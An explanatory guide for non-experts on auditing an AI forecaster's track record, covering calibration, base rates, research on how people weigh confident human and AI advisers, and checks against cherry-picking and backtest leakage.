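# How non-experts can audit an AI forecaster's track record

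## What an AI forecaster's track record contains

An AI forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a parliament passes a bill before June. Its track record lists the probabilities it has given and what then happened. Companies now sell such forecasts and research groups publish them, and the people who use them or oversee their use are rarely statisticians. They can still check much of a track record, because most of the work is counting and averaging.

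Most AI forecasters are built around a general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, which its developers trained on huge amounts of text but did not design specifically for forecasting. Builders add search tools and a fixed research procedure, called a scaffold. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting start-up Mantic describes this combination of an off-the-shelf model and specialised research as the approach that had done best in tournaments.

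The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the system from another start-up, Cassi AI, produces a forecast. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several language models make forecasts from what remains, and a further model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. Hobbyists build similar systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners it surveyed from an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts for each question. Winners ran a language model about 28 times per question, compared with about seven times for the other entrants. The probability that a customer sees therefore depends on the whole system, and if the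 seller swaps in a new model, the existing track record in effect belongs to a different forecaster.

### Who relies on AI forecasters

Traders were early users of these systems, running them on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on such a market in seven months. Policy researchers use AI forecasters to handle large numbers of questions. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a press report, quotes Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs forecasting work at the research organisation RAND. He says human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all the questions RAND follows. Political scientists have also begun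 to publish AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch, which monitors the state of American democracy, prints AI forecasts from three companies next to those of its expert panel.

AI forecasts are also cheap enough for anyone with a passing interest. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a test in which a system from FutureSearch was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It charged $8 and took five minutes to give a probability of 7%, with a page of reasons and 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone identified as highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave between 5% and 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but three forecasters can share a mistake, and nobody will know the outcome before 2040.

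It is risky for a customer to judge a forecast by its reasons. As Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, "Experts and LLMs share a talent for plausible self-justification" (LLMs are large language models). Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that a system can print a coherent chain of reasoning and then reach a conclusion that the chain does not support, and that this is especially hard to catch in forecasting because the true answer does not exist yet. Reasons are still useful. de Neufville (2026), a professional forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and that a bare probability gives them little to go on. But good reasons are no evidence that the probabilities are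 accurate, so to judge accuracy a customer needs past forecasts whose outcomes are known.

In late 2026, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with the best people on ordinary questions about politics, business and current affairs. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says they now equal or beat top human performance on these questions, though experts still rate them below superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an opposition win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI has also, for the first time, won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and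 bots. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one much-quoted claim of parity compares today's systems with human forecasts from 2024.

None of this shows that a particular product forecasts well. In Wilson's results, a team that pooled all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the ten best did, and a buyer may be considering any one of them.

### The parts of a record

A record is a table with one row for each forecast. Every row needs a dated question, the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome. Here are four invented rows:

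| Question | Forecast made | Probability | Settled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the port reopen to cargo ships before 1 May? | 3 March | 70% | 22 April | Yes |
| Will the central bank cut its main rate in April? | 3 March | 20% | 16 April | No |
| Will the two firms sign a merger agreement before 1 June? | 10 March | 70% | 1 June | No |
| Will the minister leave office before 1 July? | 10 March | 20% | 9 June | Yes |

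Later arithmetic is easier with the probability written as a number between 0 and 1 (0.7 for 70%) and the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The question has to contain a rule for deciding the answer and a date by which the answer is due. A good example is the Metaculus tournament question in *FutureEval Spring Results* on whether OpenAI would file a first registration statement for a stock market listing with the US securities regulator before 15 March 2026. It specifies a document, an agency and a deadline, so two people checking it would agree on whether it happened. The question about colds is much worse. The human superforecaster gave a range because the question could mean halving either the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one. FutureSearch pointed out in its answer that the United States does not routinely count colds across the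 population. A question like this may never have a clear outcome.

(Some questions ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. An auditor can turn these into yes-or-no questions by fixing a threshold, provided the forecaster gave a probability for that threshold.)

The date of a forecast matters as much as its deadline. Xu and colleagues define forecasting as a task in which the forecaster may use only information available before the moment of forecasting, and the outcome becomes observable only afterwards. Two forecasters who answer on different dates may not have the same chance of being right. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports that Mantic generated its forecasts on 16 June, FutureSearch generated its forecasts between 7 and 27 July, and the experts could answer until 27 July. An expert who answered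 on the last day had almost six weeks of news that was not available to Mantic's system. If that expert's forecast turns out to be more accurate, the extra news may be part of the reason.

Finally, the outcome column needs four possible entries: yes, no, open and annulled. Organisers usually annul a question because events have made its wording unworkable. Only settled questions, those with a known yes or no, can count towards a score (forecasting sites usually call them "resolved"). The other rows still belong in the table, so that an auditor can see how many there are and ask why. Bright Line Watch keeps both annulled and settled questions on display so that its record stays complete.

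### What a single outcome can show

In the invented table, the forecaster gave the merger a 70% chance, and the firms did not sign. Among many events that each have a 70% chance, about three in ten do not happen, so the forecast may still have been sound. The port did reopen, but that is weak evidence that the forecast was good, because a forecaster who had given 55% or 99% could point to the same success.

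A single row of the record is only weak evidence about whether its forecast was right. If the true chance of the port reopening was 70%, a yes was 1.4 times as likely as it would have been at 50% (0.7 divided by 0.5), so a yes favours 70% over 50% only slightly. One outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A miss is stronger evidence against a forecast close to those extremes than against a 70% forecast, but it still doesn't refute it.

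Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI did solve one. That miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander's broader complaint is that the same kinds of forecaster have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. Some experts still deny that there is a problem, but repeated misses in the same direction are at least the right kind of evidence for judging whether there is one.

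The auditor has to put forecasts into groups, because a single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was sound. The auditor can take every question to which the forecaster gave 70% and count how many of the events happened. If there were 40 such questions and 28 of the events happened, the forecasts held up, because 28 is 70% of 40. A few more or a few fewer would be ordinary luck. If only 15 had happened, something would be wrong with the forecasts.

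### Calibration, base rate and overconfidence

Counting in groups like this checks calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so the single forecast about the port can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

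The base rate is how often events of the kind in question happen overall. If 40 of 100 questions in a record ended in a yes, the base rate in that record is 40%. A forecaster cannot know this figure in advance, but it can often estimate one from history, such as how many past ministers left office within four months or how many announced mergers went through. Good forecasters rely on such estimates. In the Metaculus synthesis, 40% of the top fifteen winners in the autumn 2025 tournament had their systems calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. An auditor can also use the base rate to get a sense of how hard the questions were. The Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of a forecaster that is always right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which demonstrates no skill.

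Overconfidence here means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify, regardless of how confident the forecaster sounds. For example, a forecaster that gives an event a 5% chance is overconfident if such events happen 20% of the time. De Neufville, who generally admires AI forecasters, says they are sometimes overconfident and adds that people are too.

Some causes of overconfidence in AI forecasters are mundane. Builders in Metaculus's tournaments repeatedly described bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain answer. One such error can erase a season's gains, which is probably why 38% of the autumn 2025 winners kept their systems' probabilities between a set minimum and maximum. These caps limit the damage from an error but don't make the underlying forecasts better informed.

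### Three forecasters and the same 100 questions

In a hypothetical record of 100 settled questions, 40 of the events happened, so the base rate is 40%. Three forecasters answered all 100 questions before the outcomes were known.

Forecaster A gave 40% on every question. Forecaster B divided the questions into two groups, giving 20% to 60 of them and 70% to the other 40. In the first group 12 events happened, and in the second 28 did. Forecaster C used the same two groups but gave 5% to the first and 95% to the second.

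| | The 60 questions B thought less likely | The 40 questions B thought more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 40% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 70% |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 95% |
| Events that happened | 12 of 60 (20%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

A is calibrated because it gave 40% to 100 events and 40 of them happened. B is also calibrated in both of its groups. C is overconfident at both ends. It gave 5% to the 60 less likely events, so about three should have happened, but 12 did. It gave 95% to the 40 more likely events, so about 38 should have happened, but only 28 did.

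If these three forecasters were products and the budget covered only one, it would help to choose before seeing any scores and to note the reasons for the choice. A's single figure matched the overall frequency exactly, but a client who asked about the port and the minister would have received the same number for both. C's forecasts are the easiest to act on, and 28 of its 40 near-certainties came true. B's 70% can look like hedging by comparison.

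An audit begins with that choice because a confident manner is easily mistaken for accuracy. The auditor then checks that the record is complete, that the forecasts were made in advance, and that the questions resemble the ones the client cares about. Next, the auditor looks at the scores and checks whether a weak score reflects poor calibration or a failure to tell likely events from unlikely ones. After that, the auditor compares the record with a baseline, which is a simple or rival forecaster on the same questions, and allows for luck. Finally, the auditor looks for ways a poor forecaster could have passed all of these checks.

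## How people judge forecasters by their confidence

In experiments on advice, people often prefer the adviser who states more extreme probabilities, even when that adviser is right no more often than a cautious one. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is more accurate and knowledgeable. Other experiments have found that people turn against a confident adviser once they see the adviser's mistakes. People can react this way only if they learn how the advice turned out, and customers of an AI forecaster may wait months to learn that.

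### Two advisers who were right equally often

In *Good probabilistic forecasters*, Yates, Price and colleagues (1996) suggested that people who use forecasts prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested this idea in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident.

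In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always leaned the same way on a given stock, but the overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points in that direction. When the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, for example, the overconfident one gave it 80%. Both leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks.

About two thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. His extra confidence also made students think he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence even affected how many correct calls they thought he had made, although they had seen the results and the advisers' totals were identical.

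The comparison between Forecasters B and C has the same design. Both leaned the same way on every question, so both were on the right side of 50% for the same 76 questions (48 events that didn't happen and 28 that did). The only difference was that C's forecasts were further from 50%, by 15 points on the less likely events and 25 points on the more likely ones. The success rates are also close, at 76% of the questions and 75% of the stocks.

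The students may have had a better reason for their choice. Sah and colleagues point out that someone who looked at each stock separately would have seen the overconfident adviser come closer to the outcome 18 times out of 24. Price and Stone themselves allowed that participants might have preferred him because his judgments were easier to tell apart, not because they took his confidence as a sign of knowledge.

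The same thing happens with C. Someone who checks which forecaster was closer on each of the 100 questions will score it 76 to 24 in C's favour. That tally is correct, but it ignores the size of the misses, and C's misses are always worse than B's. It also doesn't show C's overconfidence, which appears only when the auditor groups the questions. An auditor should therefore avoid judging two forecasters by counting wins, even though it feels natural.

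### What changes when people see the outcomes

Research on witnesses seems to point the other way. Sah and colleagues summarise experiments from 2007 and 2008 in which Tenney and colleagues asked participants to assess hypothetical eyewitness testimony. Participants found a confident witness much less credible after learning that the witness had made an error, but an error reduced a less confident witness's credibility far less.

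Tenney and colleagues concluded that people initially assume an adviser is well calibrated, which favors confident advisers. When people get evidence about how well the adviser's confidence matches the facts, they rely on that evidence instead. The researchers use "well calibrated" to mean confident when right and unconfident when wrong, a looser standard than matching stated probabilities to frequencies. This theory and the confidence heuristic both predict that people will prefer the confident adviser when nobody knows the outcomes, and their predictions differ only once the outcomes are known.

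Sah and colleagues ran two studies to work out why the earlier results disagreed. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, so they were judging an existing fact, not forecasting. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges, saw an adviser's answer, and could then revise their own. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $100 prize.

The fictional advisers were either confident, saying they were 95% sure on average, or unconfident, averaging 30%. Each was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five. Because the researchers set confidence and accuracy separately, they could measure the effect of each. In earlier studies that used advisers' natural confidence, the confident advisers had often been more accurate, so participants may have been sensible to follow them.

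In the first study, 184 people, most of them students, learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. Confidence slightly raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers, from 3.67 to 4.00, and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. The researchers also measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their own first estimate toward the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no clear difference to persuasion.

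The second study had 377 participants and varied how easily they could find out whether the adviser had been right. One group found out for free after every photograph, another never found out, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, half of what a perfect guess earned.

| Could participants find out whether the adviser was right? | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unconfident advisers | Did the adviser's accuracy affect persuasion? |
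|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, for free | 0.72 | 0.63 (could be luck) | Yes: 0.82 for accurate advisers, 0.53 for inaccurate ones |
| No | 0.93 | 0.60 | No: 0.77 and 0.79 |
| Only by paying | 0.77 | 0.54 | No clear effect |

When feedback was free, participants again rated the confident but wrong adviser least credible, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for an adviser who was equally wrong but less confident. They rated an accurate adviser about the same whether unconfident (4.27) or confident (4.41), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

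Participants who couldn't check the answers moved their estimates almost all the way to those of confident advisers, though their credibility ratings were more cautious. They gave an accurate, confident adviser a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants who could check. But both groups moved about as far towards that adviser's estimates (0.89 and 0.84). So a customer who feels properly sceptical about an unproven forecaster may still be relying on it heavily.

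The participants who had to pay for feedback were closest to an auditor's situation, because checking a track record also takes time or money. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. On average, those with a confident adviser bought feedback on 0.63 of the five photographs, and those with an unconfident adviser bought it on 1.58. The confident advisers were no more accurate, so they needed checking at least as much.

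Among participants who never paid to check an adviser, confident advisers scored 0.83 for persuasion and unconfident ones 0.42. Among those who paid at least once, the scores were 0.67 and 0.68, so confidence no longer gave an advantage. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because participants chose whether to buy and the buyers may already have been warier. The finding that participants checked confident advisers less often doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned advisers at random. It is sensible to decide how thoroughly to check each forecaster before reading any of its forecasts.

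It is still unclear why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw the outcomes. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students were less attentive because they had no money at stake, and that 15 extra points of confidence may have been too little to notice. The advisers in Sah and colleagues' own study were much easier to tell apart, because five misses in a row would happen only about once in three million attempts if an adviser's 95% confidence were justified. C's failures are much harder to notice because C is right on most questions, and its 24 misses are scattered among 76 successes. People's ability to catch a confident adviser who is always wrong is therefore only weak evidence that they would catch C.

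Experience alone may not correct a good first impression either. Leong and Zaki, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe three experiments in which participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than chance, some were no better, and others were worse. Participants met each adviser many times but still followed the advice more than its accuracy justified.

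Leong and Zaki modelled how participants' beliefs changed and traced this overestimation to two causes working together. People expected too much of the advisers at the start, then gave too much weight to evidence that fitted those expectations. Neither cause was enough by itself to produce lasting overestimates. In the second experiment, the researchers gave participants accurate expectations about each adviser in advance, and the excess trust disappeared. For anyone planning an audit, this suggests that accurate information about a forecaster helps most before people start using the forecaster.

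In the third experiment, one group of participants gave the advisers star ratings, and the researchers showed the averages to a second group. The ratings were too generous, and the second group was even more over-optimistic than the first. A customer who chooses an AI forecaster based on testimonials could likewise repeat other customers' mistakes.

### Manner, wording and agreement

The evidence doesn't show that people demand certainty, although these findings might tempt a forecaster to hide its uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability, gave a range of outcomes, or called one event more likely than another. When they had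 to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

Price and Stone made a different comparison, between two advisers who both gave probabilities, one bolder than the other. People may accept numerical uncertainty in general and still prefer the bolder of two numbers. Given Gaertig and Simmons's results, an honest forecaster can say 70% without apologising for it and probably lose little respect. The results also give an auditor a reason to separate a forecast's tone from its content. "We are highly confident in our 60% estimate" and "It's hard to say, perhaps 60%" are the same forecast and should get the same score.

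The choice of which outcome to name can change how competent a forecaster seems. *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces an abstract describing experiments by Bagchi and Ince. People in the experiments judged a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning to be more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gave it a 30% chance. They also judged the 70% forecast to be more accurate.

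In a match that one side must win, a 30% chance for one team is a 70% chance for the other, so neither forecast is bolder. Bagchi and Ince explain that people focus on the event in the question, so they read a low probability as the forecaster's doubt about the forecast, when it expresses a fairly strong expectation that the event won't happen.

This would make B look worse than it should, because someone scanning the record might take B's many 20% forecasts for weak ones. A 20% chance that an event will happen is an 80% chance that it won't, which is a firmer forecast than B's 70% ones. An auditor can restate every probability below 50% this way before judging how bold a forecaster is. This also helps when comparing products, since one company may ask whether a bill will pass and another whether it will fail.

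People differ in whether they take confidence as a sign of expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants forecasts about investments, products and sport, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation gave good grounds for certainty.

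In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition") seemed, if anything, to prefer the overconfident adviser more than others did. Enjoying thought is different from resisting an obvious wrong answer, so both findings can be true. But distrusting confidence is also a shortcut. A forecaster that gives a nearly certain event 97% deserves no suspicion for it, and only the record can show whether events it gives 97% happen about that often.

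Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several forecasts seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to another, and that an adviser could gain by lowering average confidence while varying it more. This reaction is partly reasonable, because a good forecaster should be surer about easy questions than hard ones. In the invented record, B is 80% sure of its answer in one group and 70% sure in the other, whereas C is always 95% sure. But a forecaster could also vary its confidence by adding random amounts to its probabilities, which would impress readers and make the forecasts worse.

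People also judge advisers by whether they agree with them. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots or, in other experiments, estimated when historical events happened. They first got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose which one to hear from on each further question.

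When participants got no feedback, they chose the adviser who agreed with them more often 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. With feedback in the dates task, the figure was 52%, close to an even split. The drop from 63% to 52% could be due to chance, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that feedback removes the bias. Feedback had a much clearer effect when one adviser was accurate and the other merely agreeable. Participants who got feedback chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, while those who got none split almost evenly, though some individuals had strong preferences.

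Favouring advisers who agree with you is reasonable when you have no other evidence of their accuracy. If two people are both better than chance and make their mistakes independently, they will agree more often the more accurate they are. Jaquiery and Yeung note that this reasoning fails if they share a bias or if the adviser tailors the advice to the listener. An AI forecaster that draws on the same newspapers as its customer is hardly independent, so its agreement with the customer's hunch is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiments tested judgments about dots and dates, not forecasts, but an auditor can still easily guard against favouring agreement by checking the forecasts that seemed right as carefully as the ones that seemed absurd.

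### How people judge an AI's confidence

The experiments on AI confidence described here used quiz questions, puzzles, photographs and a card game. None asked people to judge an AI's probabilities for real future events. Most of the tasks already had a right answer, which an experimenter could reveal within seconds. Customers of AI forecasters probably have similar habits, but these studies don't measure them directly.

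*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can tell when a language model is right. The 301 participants each saw a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old now. The researchers also used the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers to calculate its internal confidence, which participants never saw.

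When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of the models' accuracy matched the facts much less well than the models' internal confidence did. Steyvers calls this difference the calibration gap, according to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper. He distinguishes it from a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

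To measure discrimination, the researchers in effect picked one right and one wrong answer at random and checked how often the right one had the higher confidence. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, and people's confidence only about 59% or 60% of the time. The explanations gave people little help in spotting errors.

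In an experiment that varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, long ones were typically 115 words and short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The page of reasons that came with FutureSearch's forecast about colds may also earn trust just because it is long.

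People responded sensibly to plain words about uncertainty. They were less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which these phrases matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model whose wording always did. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer even when they rightly doubted it.

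Unlike these chatbots, an AI forecaster states its probability openly, so the customer doesn't have to guess how sure it is. But newer research suggests that models are still limited in judging their own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average score of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, on the same scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Good calibration on average also doesn't tell a user which particular answers are wrong. The paper gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

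When an AI states its confidence, people rely on that statement whether or not it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about half the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when it labelled a right answer high or a wrong answer low, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

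Participants also rated how useful the advice was, on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference was much smaller between advice whose confidence suited the answer, which averaged 2.21, and advice whose confidence didn't, which averaged 2.09. So participants had some sense of when the AI's confidence was misplaced, but their ratings depended more on how confident it was.

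Fregosi and colleagues call a single answer miscalibrated if the AI was highly confident and wrong, or barely confident and right. By that standard, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be miscalibrated whenever an event it had called unlikely happened, as some such events must. The experiment therefore shows how an AI's misplaced confidence in individual answers misleads people, but not how they would judge a calibrated forecaster like B.

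Perfect calibration does not guarantee that people will use a forecast well. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) demonstrated this in a card game with 703 participants. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. The game is closer to forecasting than a quiz is, although real events don't have known odds.

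In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, but the researchers chose which cards to show so that people's own impressions were more or less helpful. In the least favourable group, when the AI gave the same probability for two piles, participants tended to see more red cards from the pile that contained fewer, so their own evidence was misleading. Among participants whose first guess was poor, those in the other two groups ended up with the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least favourable group. Adjusting the AI's probabilities to account for people's own confidence helped the least favourable group by only about 2 points.

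A customer's private information affects how useful a forecast is, and the AI's track record alone doesn't show this effect. If a firm's analysts routinely adjust the AI's probabilities, it makes sense to record both the original and adjusted versions and compare their accuracy.

How an AI presents its confidence also seems to matter. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked people without specialist training to screen images for skin cancer with help from an AI. Replacing the AI's raw percentages with calibrated ones did not significantly improve how people relied on it. Calibrated figures worked better as frequencies, which state how many of a number of similar cases would turn out a certain way. People who reported more familiarity with statistics may even have been more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it.

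Most people do not notice on their own that an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

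Participants did not know which answers were right, and even with the answers, nobody could reliably tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time after ten photographs, so missing the miscalibration wasn't really a failure of intelligence. Most participants assumed that the AI's confidence was appropriate, much as Tenney and colleagues would predict. As a result, people with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice more often, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for people whose AI was well calibrated.

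Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. This time they told each person whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback after every practice photograph. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% now recognised its overconfidence. About a quarter still did not, even though they had just read this on the screen and ticked a box to confirm that they understood.

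Participants who were warned that the AI was overconfident followed its wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice. They trusted its answers less and underestimated its accuracy, which was still 70%. Its help raised their accuracy by only 8 points, not clearly more than the 7 points without the warning.

Someone who learns from an audit that a forecaster is overconfident could easily make the same mistake. C's probabilities are too extreme, but C separates likely events from unlikely ones exactly as well as B does. A client who knows this should treat C's 95% as closer to 70%, but still pay attention to which events C puts at 95%.

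## Checking that the record is complete, made in advance and relevant

The comparison between B and C took for granted that both had answered all 100 questions before anyone knew the outcomes. An auditor of a real product has to check this, because a seller can improve almost any score by changing which forecasts go into it. The checks need very little arithmetic, and an auditor can begin by putting five questions to the seller:

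| Question | What to ask for | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you fix each forecast before the outcome? | Dated copies that someone else holds | "We tested it on last year's events" |
| Is every forecast here? | A list of every question the system received, including withdrawn, skipped and open ones | A page of selected forecasts |
| How many systems did you try? | The number of versions, and this one's results since you chose it | "This is our best model" |
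| Who wrote the questions and judged the outcomes? | The full wording, and a public source for each outcome | Outcomes with no source |
| Which questions resemble mine? | Results by subject, time span and type of question | One overall score |

### Forecasts fixed in advance

The best evidence that a forecast was made in advance is a copy that the forecaster can't alter. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects such copies on a tight timetable. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, entrants download 500 questions at midnight and must submit their forecasts by the end of that day. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later and start settling them after 14 days. They never ask for forecasts on questions that have already settled, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger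 explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A customer can get much the same assurance by emailing each forecast to a colleague on the day it arrives.

Many developers report a backtest instead, in which the system forecasts past events as if it didn't know what had happened. Backtests are popular because they give a score at once, while a live test can take months or years. But because the answers already exist, they can leak to the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks through search results, training data and the choice of questions.

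Their example of the first kind is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest, which uses only questions with known answers, a system that knows the test date can rule out a yes without any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest had settled early in a way that gave away the answer, and at least 10% in another. Some researchers write their questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One set written this way asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right by exploiting such clues.

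Search results can reveal what happened after the forecast date even when the builder restricts the search to earlier pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 settled questions from Metaculus. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Some pages had changed since they first appeared. A database of missile launches dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. A box of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a missile test in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which showed that there had not been one by 2024.

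El Lahib and colleagues then measured how these leaks affected the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. They used 93 questions for which Google results had revealed the answer. A language model that read only pages without leaks scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. The same model scored 0.108 on the same questions when it read the pages that leaked most.

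Newer search tools have the same problem. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared search results saved before the outcome with searches made afterwards, on 60 settled questions. Three search services with date filters revealed the answer to between 43% and 92% of the questions. With the service that revealed the most answers, the Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.224 for the results saved before the outcome.

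Training data is harder to inspect. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for each model's training text, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is only a rough guide. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its response to a question about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year was that it had no knowledge of one. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the leaders' November meeting. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed the planned meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the system can't search the web and the developer hasn't since added news to its instructions.

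Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions and found that models pretending not to know an outcome behaved differently from models that didn't know it. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the gap between their Brier scores at 52%.

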